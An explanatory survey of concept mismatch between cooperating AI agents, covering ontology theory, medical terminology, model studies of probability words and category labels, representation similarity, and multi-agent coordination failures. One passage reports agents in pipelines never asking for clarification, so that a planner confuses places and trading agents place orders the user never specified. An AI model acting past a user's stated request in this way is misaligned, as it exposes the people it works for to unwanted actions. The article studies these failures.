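# Concept mismatch between cooperating AI models, and what medical terminology standards teach about it

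## What it means for two agents to share a word but not a concept

Concept mismatch is a communication failure in which two parties apply the same word to different sets of things. People who build databases, expert systems and hospital records have dealt with it for decades. It now also concerns AI agents, which are AI models that act on a task and exchange messages with other agents. Developers often split work among several agents, so that one writes an instruction, usually an ordinary English phrase, and another carries it out.

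*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes certifying terms by testing, gives a simple example. A policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent takes "high-risk" to cover any concern at all, while the execution agent takes it to cover only severe ones. The execution agent receives the instruction intact and follows it, and both agents proceed as if they were enforcing one policy. Depending on which agent reads the term more broadly, the system either misses real threats or flags routine cases.

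Suppose the two agents work for a payments company and judge the same ten invented payments.

| | Payment | Policy agent | Execution agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipient is on a sanctions list | high-risk | high-risk |
| 2 | Owner reported the card stolen yesterday | high-risk | high-risk |
| 3 | Account emptied an hour after a password reset | high-risk | high-risk |
| 4 | First payment to a new country | high-risk | not |
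| 5 | Three times the customer's usual amount | high-risk | not |
| 6 | Billing and delivery addresses differ | high-risk | not |
| 7 | Customer's identity document expired last week | high-risk | not |
| 8 | Monthly rent to the same landlord | not | not |
| 9 | Supermarket purchase | not | not |
| 10 | Refund from a familiar shop | not | not |

The policy agent applies the term to seven payments and the execution agent to three. They disagree on payments 4 to 7, four of the ten. The execution agent would report payments 1, 2 and 3, and the policy agent would accept all three, so nothing in the report would point to a problem. If the agents' concepts were swapped, the report would list seven payments, four of them wrong by the policy agent's definition, and anyone who read through it could notice the errors.

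The contradiction rate depends on how neutral verdicts are counted. Schoenegger and colleagues allow neutral as a third verdict and count separately the cases where one agent decides and the other stays neutral. If the execution agent had stayed neutral on payment 7, there would be three contradictions among the nine payments on which both agents took a side. The rate also depends on which cases are chosen. Adding twenty more supermarket purchases would lower it from 40% to 13% without changing how either agent reads the term.

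### Label, concept, definition and extension

The label is the word, phrase or code that one agent sends to another, here "high-risk". The concept is what an agent takes the label to mean, and it shows in the cases to which the agent applies the label. Those cases are the label's extension, which is payments 1 to 7 for the policy agent and payments 1 to 3 for the execution agent. Concept mismatch means that two agents use the same label with different extensions. A definition is written wording meant to fix the concept, such as "a payment that could cause serious loss". It may do little to prevent a mismatch, since two agents can differ over "serious" as easily as over "high-risk".

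Ten cases give only a sample of a concept. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, makes the difference precise using blocks on a table. The extension of "above" in the present arrangement is the set of pairs in which the first block is above the second. Guarino treats the meaning of "above" as a function that gives the right set of pairs for every possible arrangement. If D is the set of blocks and W is the set of all possible arrangements, this function is ρ: W → 2^(D×D). Two agents can agree on all of today's payments and still have different functions, and the difference will appear only when a new kind of payment arrives.

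Guarino grants that this treatment has a flaw. It counts "triangle" and "trilateral" as one concept because they pick out the same figures in every possible world, although one word is about angles and the other about sides. The flaw does no harm for agents that only have to sort cases the same way.

### Four ways in which two vocabularies can meet

In *Comparing Conceptual Structures* (1989), Shaw and Gaines distinguished four ways in which two people's terms and concepts can match or differ. They worked on expert systems, programs that hold the knowledge of human specialists, and had to combine the knowledge of several specialists who might share only some of their terms.

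| Label | Concept | Name | With the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | consensus | Both write "high-risk" and flag the same seven payments |
| same | different | conflict | Both write "high-risk"; one flags seven payments, the other three |
| different | same | correspondence | One writes "high-risk", the other "needs review"; both mean the same seven |
| different | different | contrast | One sorts payments by risk, the other by currency |

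Shaw and Gaines use the term "conflict" for concept mismatch, where two agents use the same word for different concepts. They use "correspondence" for the case where agents use different words for the same concept. Correspondence wastes some effort, but agents tend to discover it without help, because an unfamiliar word gives the agent receiving it a reason to ask what it means. In a conflict, the agent has no such reason to ask because it already knows the word.

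Researchers looked for conflicts by having people judge the same things separately. In a study of geographers who specialised in mapping techniques, one expert supplied eleven techniques and twelve scales, and rated each technique from 1 to 5 on each scale. One scale ran from "requires no model" to "requires model". A second expert, who by the researchers' account worked very closely with the first, then rated the same techniques on the same scales without seeing the first expert's ratings. The two agreed clearly on four scales and disagreed clearly on five. The scale about models tied for the lowest match, at 47.7 out of 100. The first expert thought that probability mapping requires a model, and the second thought that it does not. The researchers found that the answer depended on what one means by "model".

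Shaw and Gaines also caution that such comparisons may miss a difference in meaning if the list of things to judge lacks the item that would reveal it. They do not regard every conflict as a mistake. Experts can have good reasons to use a term differently, and pressure to settle on one meaning may lead them to agree formally while still using the term in different ways.

### False agreement

Guarino's work explains how an apparent consensus can also arise without anyone pressing for it. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Guarino treats it as a set of logical axioms that rule out wrong readings of a vocabulary. The axioms rarely rule out every wrong reading, so an ontology usually permits more readings than its designers had in mind.

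Suppose two systems, A and B, share a vocabulary. I_A and I_B are the readings that each side intends, and O_A and O_B are the wider sets that each ontology permits. O_A and O_B can overlap even when I_A and I_B have nothing in common. Anyone who compares the two ontologies will find this overlap, but it lies entirely outside what the two sides mean. In a later talk, *Ontology and Terminology*, Guarino (2006) called it the "area of false agreement".

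Guarino, in *The Challenge of Semantic Integration and the Role of Ontologies*, illustrates this mismatch with two database tables. Both have columns for variety and quantity, and both list 12 of Granny Smith, 10 of Golden Delicious and 15 of Stark Delicious. One table records an apple producer's fruit and the other a juice producer's juice. A program could merge them without an error and report a meaningless total of 24 for Granny Smith, because it would have added fruit to juice.

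*Ontology, Ontologies and the "I" of FAIR* (Guizzardi, 2020) gives the example of a transplant database whose rules allow a record in which the donor, recipient and surgeon are the same person. Two databases with rules this loose could accept exactly the same records even though their designers meant to allow different ones. In Guizzardi's view, a false belief that two systems agree can be a serious problem, while open disagreement between them need not be.

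Some later sources use "false agreement" more broadly. The *Semantic Interoperability Overview* from Health-RI, a health data organisation, also applies it to cases where different terms have the same meaning. Shaw and Gaines call this correspondence, and it is more likely to produce a false disagreement, so the narrower sense seems more useful. Health-RI adds that an ontology can also be too strict and exclude valid cases. A loose system and a strict one will still accept some of the same cases, which can look like agreement.

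The payments example is milder than Guarino's because the two extensions overlap, and the agents do agree on payments 1 to 3. But the policy agent sees only those three payments.

### Telling concept mismatch from other failures

Published counts of failures in multi-agent systems do not isolate concept mismatch. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports one breakdown in which specification problems, such as ambiguous role definitions, account for about 42% of multi-agent failures and "inter-agent misalignment" for about 37%. It describes the second category as including both conflicting assumptions and context that never reaches the agent that needs it. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from such failures, defines the category as agents' failure to track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. Concept mismatch could count as either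 a specification problem or inter-agent misalignment. Diagnosing it in a particular failure requires ruling out three other explanations.

One way to test whether a disagreement comes from missing information is to give both agents the same complete record and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, one of them lacked a fact. If they have a concept mismatch, they will still differ. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) measures the effect of a missing fact using tasks in which three teams change a shared setting, undo the change or apply it again, and a language model must work out which version now stands. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When the event was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, not significantly better than the one in three expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, majority votes and separate reviewer roles did not help, but adding a single sentence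 that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

A test for faulty reasoning is to have the agent work through the case again, checking each step against its own reading of the term. If the execution agent passed payment 2 because it misread a date, it should reverse the verdict, since a stolen card is high-risk by its own standard. It will pass payment 5 again, because on its reading there was no mistake.

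**Conflicting goals.** The test is to give both agents the same objective and see whether they still differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws the line in this way: miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective, and conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ. (Shaw and Gaines mean something else by "conflict", which is itself a small case of one label with two concepts.)

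Behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery inside a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she thinks all buildings are barriers, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. An observer who overlooks this will conclude that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes based on the story, a program that inferred only preferences confidently reached that wrong conclusion, while one that inferred both preferences and the walker's understanding of the maze got it right. Similarly, someone who watched the execution agent let four payments through might suspect that it was trying to keep the number of flags down. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that shared concepts have to come before shared values,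 and gives the example of an adult and a child who may struggle to agree on how to divide juice fairly because their concepts divide up the world differently.

Heng proves that agents who only talk to each other cannot recover a fact that none of them has observed. That limit does not apply to concept mismatch, because each agent can reveal how it understands the word by judging a case. One question about payment 4 would have exposed the mismatch, but neither agent had a reason to ask it.

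### How a label travels between agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it assembles the input from instructions, documents and earlier messages, then acts on the output. In a team of agents, that software places one model's output in another model's input. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this traffic as running text, tool calls (structured requests to a program) and files. All of these carry labels, and the receiving model has to supply the concepts from its training, its standing instructions and whatever else is in its input. Even two copies of one model can therefore attach different concepts to the same label. Schoenegger and colleagues name further training, different system prompts and independent updates as causes.

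Yuan and colleagues separate three layers of communication: whether a message arrives, whether the receiver can parse it, and whether both sides mean the same thing by it. They examined 18 agent communication protocols and found that support for the first two layers is increasingly mature, but support for the third is thin. In their example, current protocols deliver and parse the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" correctly but have no built-in step for asking which Springfield. "High-risk" is arguably harder, because the execution agent could find both Springfields on a map but has no way to see that "high-risk" has a second reading.

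### Vocabularies, ontologies and information models

A controlled vocabulary is a maintained list of permitted terms, each with a fixed identifier and an intended meaning. The policy agent might then send the code R3 instead of the phrase "high-risk". This removes synonyms and spelling variants, but the two agents could still apply R3 to different payments. An ontology also states relations, for instance that every payment to a sanctioned recipient is high-risk. Guarino's 2006 talk ranks such resources by precision, with examples from sports. A glossary lists "tennis" and "football", a taxonomy places tennis under court games, and a full logical theory states that a court game is an athletic game played on a court. A more precise resource rules out more wrong readings, but Guarino's 1998 paper warns that a detailed ontology is harder to develop and to reason with.

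An information model is the structure of a record or message, whose fields hold the terms. It matters because the same code can convey different information in different fields. The code for diabetes describes the patient in a "diagnosis" field but a relative in a "family history" field. The *semantic interoperability* glossary entry from SNOMED, publisher of the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, attributes shared meaning between health applications to the combination of terminology and information architecture. *Suggestions for extending the FAIR Principles based on a linguistic perspective*, which concerns research data sharing, likewise treats agreement on terms and agreement on schemas as separate requirements.

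Medicine is a useful comparison because it has spent decades trying to give each code the same meaning across independent systems. It has built large vocabularies such as SNOMED CT and message standards such as those of HL7, and people have studied how well they work in practice. Those studies can help check Guarino's complaints that standard vocabularies take a long time to define, adapt badly, and often contain ambiguous or circular definitions that people then implement incorrectly.

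Guizzardi holds that systems which exchange meaning always connect people in the end, with the possible exception of strong AI. The comparison between medical terminology and AI agents is weak on this point, because a clinician who reads an odd code in a patient's record can stop and query it, but there may be no person reading what two agents exchange.

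## How far language models agree on what words mean

A language model learns a meaning for a phrase like "high-risk" in training, before any developer gives it instructions. The more these learned meanings differ between models, the more common concept mismatch should be. Researchers have tested how much they differ by asking models to apply the same words and by comparing the internal states those words produce.

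### Words for probability

Probability words make a convenient test because their meanings can be expressed as numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models from six developers on 11 such expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". In one prompt, they asked for a single whole number and spelled out the scale, which some models had reversed in preliminary tests: 0 for an event that will definitely not happen, 50 for a coin flip and 100 for an event that definitely will. In a second prompt, they asked for the same number and a three- or four-sentence reason. Each model answered each prompt ten times for each word.

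On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, according to a human benchmark that pools 20 earlier studies. The models almost matched one another on the values of "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The clear exception was "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also differed from one another more over this word than over any other. People disagree about it too, with some taking it to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to a half, so the human average of 37 may describe few people.

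A gap of this size could change what an agent does. Suppose one agent tells another that fraud is "possible", meaning a chance of about 37%, and the second agent blocks any payment with more than a 45% chance of fraud. If the second agent takes "possible" to mean 51%, it will block the payment, even though the first agent's estimate was below the threshold.

The models came closer than people to treating "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. The values of exact opposites should add up to 100, and the human averages fell 15 points short, compared with about 4 for the models. Apart from the three fixed points, the models also tended to give higher numbers than people, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". A shift that all models share would not cause misunderstandings between agents, but it would mislead a person reading their messages.

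Asking for a reason made most models more consistent across trials but, according to the researchers, increased disagreement between models. The evidence for increased disagreement is weaker. It comes mostly from smaller open models such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, whose values for "possible" and "probable" moved further from the human average when they had to give reasons. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because explaining the word brought up more than one reading of it. A few explanations misread the task. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reading the scale backwards, and another model estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text. An agent that explains a term the same way every time may therefore be no more likely to agree with another agent on what it means.

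The researchers also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They drew 30 numbers between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe each one. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. They repeated this round trip five times for each number, or 150 times per model. A model's score is the average of |x − x̂|, where x is the starting number and x̂ is the number that came back.

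A model that answers with only k evenly spaced values will be off by 25/k points on average, even if it always picks the closest one, because each value has to cover a range 100/k points wide. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Distinct numbers returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
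| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the smaller models did worse than a constant answer of 50. The researchers also shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing would do as well, and Mistral-7B was the only model to fail this test however strictly they applied it. Larger models seem to do better. Within the GPT-5 family, the average error rose from 4.6 points for the full-size model to 9.0 for a "mini" version and 26.8 for a "nano" one. Developers therefore have reason to be careful when they pair a large planning agent with a cheap one that carries out the work. Current large models may well do better than any in the test.

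A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself, and two such models can still interpret the same phrase differently. Petridis and colleagues did not test the setup closest to what agents do, in which one model picks the phrase and another turns it back into a number. They also used only one wording for each prompt, which may have affected their results.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values people assign to words such as "likely" and "possible" predict which of a model's answers are right. They compiled human values for 115 expressions, using an average of 336 ratings per expression. These values predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Models also often attached more confidence to "possible" than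 people do. Duan and colleagues propose fitting a separate table of values to each model from its record of right and wrong answers, which means that "likely" can stand for different numbers when different models use it.

### Category labels and written principles

Most labels that agents exchange have no number attached, and the only way to find out how a model uses them is to give it cases. Researchers have studied the label "hate speech" most closely in this way, because online platforms use models to detect it. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Google's Perspective API. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase. According to a university summary, the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting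 hate speech*, the systems agreed more closely on sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender than on those about groups defined by education, interest or class. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to apply the label. Fasching and Lelkes attribute the disagreement to systematic differences in where each system sets the threshold for hate speech.

A good test score does not rule out such differences. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of cases can disagree on up to 10% if they make errors on different cases. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found such differences among four recent models that all scored above 95% on HateCheck, a public test suite. They used 421 HateCheck templates, each of which repeats a sentence for seven groups and changes only the group's name. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage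 points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not close the gap.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash changed its verdict with the group in only 0.9% of the hateful templates, against 10.5% for Hy4. A developer who chose these two models for two agents, on the strength of their scores, would have no warning that they differ over women in particular. (Fasching and Lelkes found comparatively good agreement on gender, but with older systems and different sentences.)

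Wang and Song also found 26 sentences on which all four models contradicted HateCheck's labels. If the models' mistakes were independent, there would have been about three. In 24 of the 26, the abuse was aimed at an individual or another target that HateCheck does not treat as protected, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck does not count such abuse as hate speech, but all four models do. Two agents can therefore agree with each other while both misunderstand the person who wrote their instructions.

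Developers also give models whole sentences to apply, such as principles for deciding which of two answers is better. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models apply the same principles, which models had drafted from examples, to the same pairs of answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer 73% of the time. The corresponding figure for a single model compared with itself was 80.5%, and guessing would give about 50%. Of the 27 points of disagreement between models, 19.5 would therefore occur even if the models did not differ, which leaves 7.5 for differences in how they understand a principle. Counting disagreements without this baseline overstates how common concept mismatch is.

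The average also hides large differences between rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged scenarios against 56 rules, and for two of the rules at least one model dissented in more than 85% of scenarios. One of the two concerns responses that "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", a phrase on which few people would expect agreement. A single dissenter counts, so the 85% figure overstates how often any two models differ. But one dissenter among five still puts four of the ten possible pairs in disagreement, so the average pair differed in at least 34% of scenarios on these rules.

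*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that at least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, and that most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. But each scenario forces a choice between two values, so two models could understand both values the same way and still disagree because they rank them differently. That is closer to a difference in goals than to concept mismatch.

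Some developers use such disagreements to find unclear passages in a written specification. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes doing this by comparing verdicts from several vendors' models. The models must come from different vendors because models from one family share biases and can agree even when the text is unclear. For the same reason, two agents built on one model may agree about "high-risk" but stop agreeing if their developer moves one of them to another vendor's model.

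### Comparing concept spaces

Tests of behaviour cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so some researchers look inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which one can picture as a point in space. Researchers can't compare two models' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length (768 numbers per word in one model and 5,120 in another, for example) and no number in one has a fixed counterpart in the other.

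The distances between words are easier to compare across models than the words' positions. Suppose one model places "fraud", "theft" and "rent" at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and another places them at 10, 12 and 20. The distances are 1, 4 and 5 in the first model and 2, 8 and 10 in the second. The second model's distances are all twice the first's, so the words have the same arrangement at a different scale.

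Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, extends this idea to hundreds of words. For n words it starts from an n × n table for each model, K and L, in which each entry gives the similarity between the vectors of two words. It removes the averages, so that moving all the points together makes no difference, and then measures how well the tables match:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

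HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is roughly the sum of the products of matching entries, so CKA works much like a correlation coefficient. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) used this measure and found strong agreement among 23 models from six families. The researchers placed about 300 words in fixed sentences such as "Thinking of the following concept" and compared how the models arranged the words at matching depths. CKA stayed above 0.7 through nearly the whole network for most pairs of models, including pairs from different developers. The agreement dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled the contexts, so it does not come from the words alone.

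The same study shows that context shifts concepts in related ways in different models. When the researchers used a sentence that asked about feelings or typical situations, each word shifted in its own direction. They could use the pattern of shifts in one Qwen model to predict, well above chance, how held-back words would shift in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. The shifts matter for agents because an agent always reads a label in context, and its standing instructions are part of that context.

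A shared feature dictionary is another way to compare models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each model, and the entries of two separate dictionaries match only in part. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and decoder out of it. Half of the training selects the entries to switch on for a stretch of text by a vote across the four models, and the other half uses the selection from one model, picked at random, for all of them. This lets the dictionary work later with a single model.

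The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. The correlation between models in the strength of its entries was 1.8 times as high as in separate dictionaries that the researchers matched up afterwards. However, the training rewarded this agreement, because one of its goals was to rebuild each model's activations from another model's entries. The result shows that the four models can share a dictionary, but not that they have the same concepts.

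Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, reached a less encouraging result with a finer measure. They sorted the activations for words and word fragments in running text into clusters, separately for each model, and treated each cluster as a concept. They then took pairs of fragments and checked whether the two models treated each pair alike, either by putting both in one cluster or by keeping them apart. The same count works on the ten payments from the earlier example. If each agent's verdicts form two clusters, the policy agent and the execution agent treat 21 of the 45 possible pairs alike, which gives a score of 0.47. (The researchers' version also allows partial membership of a cluster.)

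On this measure, Qwen models of different sizes matched well, but a Llama model and a Qwen model of about the same size matched only weakly. Further training affected the match less than a change of family did. Scores between versions of one Llama model from successive stages of training stayed above 0.8, which is higher than is typical between different models.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Specht and colleagues found that the common linear form of CKA hid most of the fine structure within a single model, so it could well give high scores to two models that share a broad layout but differ in the details. One study also used single words in fixed sentences, while the other used running text. The evidence for weak alignment is limited too. It rests on one pair of models from different families, and typically more than half of the fragments belonged to no cluster. About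 half of the clusters in those two models reflected grammar alone, which has little to do with whether two agents understand "high-risk" in the same way.

### Why similar geometry leaves the boundary open

Two models can have a perfect CKA score and still apply a label to different cases. If both agents arranged the ten payments along a line from most to least risky, in the same order and with the same gaps, CKA would be exactly 1. The policy agent would still put its cutoff after payment 7 and the execution agent after payment 3, so they would disagree about payments 4 to 7.

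A simple classifier flags a payment when w · x > t, where x is the payment's position in the space, w is the direction that counts as "risky" and t is the threshold. CKA depends only on the positions x, so it can't detect disagreements caused by differences in w or t. Conversely, two models with quite different layouts will agree on every payment if each separates the same seven from the other three.

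A concept's label does not by itself determine the direction w. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions that represent 1,036 concepts in six models from three families. For each concept, the researchers had a model write a thousand stories that express it and a thousand that express an opposite, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The directions were arranged similarly in all six models. But the same concept can give a different direction when it is paired with a different opposite. For example, "high-risk" might have one direction when contrasted with "safe" and another when contrasted with "already reviewed". The researchers therefore treat the concept and its opposite, together with a sentence explaining the contrast, as one unit.

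Similar representations can also lead to different predictions within a single model. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed words with two meanings, such as "bank", through three models, using each word in two different sentences. In the largest model, the typical distance between the representations of the two uses rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. The model's predictions for the next word kept moving apart throughout.

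To see whether the small remaining distance mattered, Scott and colleagues copied the late-layer vector from one sentence into the other. About 95% of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those for the source sentence. They compared two uses of a word within each model, not between models. Still, if a small distance within one model can change its predictions that much, a high similarity score between two models is weak evidence that they will act alike.

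### When one agent's concept can be translated into another's

All of this evidence concerns particular models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses the general question of when an agent can be certain that its concept is expressible in another agent's terms, whatever those terms are. The paper treats a concept as a latent variable, something an agent infers without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain what they see with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B.

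The theorem uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. They assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation, meaning that each one fully explains how the two parts are connected. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

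By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ both contain the information in Alice's latent. Bob's latent must account for everything the two parts have in common, because otherwise one part would still help to predict the other once his latent is known. Bob's latent must therefore include Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

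A small example shows what the guarantee covers. Two sensors in a sealed room each send a record containing the room's temperature, which is 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees with equal probability, and the sensor's own battery level, which is unrelated to the other's. Alice's concept is the temperature. Redundancy holds because she can read the temperature from either record. Mediation holds because, once she knows the temperature, only the unrelated battery levels remain. Her concept is therefore a natural latent. Bob's concept is the temperature together with the first sensor's battery level. It also satisfies mediation, and Alice's concept follows from it by ignoring the battery level. Bob's concept does not follow from Alice's, because the battery level can't be worked out from the temperature. If both had chosen natural latents, each concept would follow from the other.

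Now suppose that they exchange the word "hot". Alice means 20 degrees or more and Bob means 30 or more, so they disagree when the room is at 20 degrees, which is a quarter of the time. Both have the full concept of temperature, and either could use it to work out the other's "hot" if told the threshold. But if Bob reports only "not hot", the room may be at 10 or 20 degrees, and Alice cannot tell whether it is hot in her sense. Her remaining uncertainty averages half a bit, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

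"Hot" meets the redundancy condition, because either sensor alone is enough to tell whether the room is hot, but it fails mediation. Someone who knows only that the room is hot in Alice's sense can still predict one sensor's reading from the other's. The same is true of any label for part of a scale, such as "likely", "severe" or "tall".

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately, and illustrate it with such a cut-off. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, so "mostly heads" is almost redundant, with an error of about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then knows the answer to within about 0.12 bits. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from coins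 that are close to fair. A cut-off on a shared scale therefore causes little trouble for values far from it, provided both sides put it in the same place.

Other everyday labels also fail the redundancy condition, though Wentworth and Lorell do not list any. Whether something is "affordable" depends on its price and somebody's income, and neither is enough to decide it alone. Recognizing a payment as "unusual" because it is three times the customer's normal amount requires knowing both the payment and the customer's history. Whether something is "hate speech" can depend on who is speaking as well as on the words, since some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them.

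Two agents may still agree about a label that fails the conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee that they can translate it. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. In the payments example, "reported stolen" comes closer than most labels to meeting the conditions, because the bank's records and the card network's records would each show the report. "High-risk" meets neither condition well, because it depends on an unstated cutoff on a scale and on facts that no single record contains.

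## How a difference in meaning becomes a coordination failure

When one agent reports to another, it reduces what it has worked out about a situation to a few words, and the receiving agent has to infer the situation from those words. A difference in meaning becomes a coordination failure when the receiving agent infers the wrong situation and takes an action that does not suit the real one.

### One label for several situations

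Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, describe writing a message as a function f: H → L, where H is the set of internal states a model can be in and L is the set of texts it can write. Many states lead to the same text, so the receiver can only estimate the sender's state h from the text f(h). They argue that this estimate, ĥ, will almost never equal h and that the errors build up over successive messages.

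They did not test this, and the argument's standard is too strict. Any useful report omits most of what the sender knows, and the receiver seldom needs what is left out. The distance between h and ĥ is also hard to interpret when the agents run on different models, because their internal states do not lie in the same space.

A theorem by Heng gives a more useful test. The receiver of a message can always act correctly if and only if at least one action is correct in every situation that fits the message. If k situations fit the message and no action is correct in more than one of them, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

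In a hypothetical power grid, a monitoring agent watches a faulty transformer and reports to a dispatch agent, which sets the load and assigns the repair crew. The monitoring agent uses "stable" to mean "not about to fail", but the dispatch agent takes it to mean "fixed".

| Actual state | Report | Dispatch agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | "stable" | Restores full load, releases the crew | Correct |
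| Still faulty, but safe at half load | "stable" | Restores full load, releases the crew | Transformer fails |
| About to fail | "unstable" | Cuts the load, keeps the crew | Correct |

The failure in the second row occurs because the label "stable" covers two states and the dispatch agent's concept of it includes only one. If its concept included both, the agent could ask which state applied, or keep the transformer at half load and the crew on site, which would be safe in either state but wasteful if the repair was complete. Because of the concept mismatch, it has no reason to do either.

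If the two agents' concepts were swapped, the mismatch would be wasteful rather than dangerous. The monitoring agent would report "stable" only after a repair, and the dispatch agent would hold the load down needlessly. The mismatch can also go unnoticed for a long time. If 95 of every 100 "stable" reports concern repaired equipment, the agents will usually work together without trouble, and their operators will have good grounds to trust them.

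Each agent would pass a test of its own work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list misinterpretation among the ways communication fails even when a single organisation controls every agent.

### Why the receiver may not ask

One question from the dispatch agent would have prevented the failure. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask such questions. In a travel pipeline, a planner turned a user's request into an itinerary for four booking agents. In a trading pipeline, a parser turned a request into orders for two execution agents. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, with place names that fit two places or trades with no order type specified.

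GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received such requests on its own. In the pipelines, it never asked, across four scenarios with three runs each. One planner confused Rhode Island with Rhodes, and the trading agents placed "BUY" orders the user had not specified.

In two of the four scenarios, Huang and colleagues did not score the later agents, because the first agent had already chosen one interpretation and passed it on as settled, so the messages the later agents received no longer gave them enough reason to ask for clarification. An agent that receives the word "stable" from another agent likewise has too little reason to ask what it means.

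The experiment is small, and GPT-4o is an old model. The comparison also changed more than the number of agents. The planner and parser had to produce an itinerary or an order, and that task alone may have discouraged questions.

### Errors along a chain

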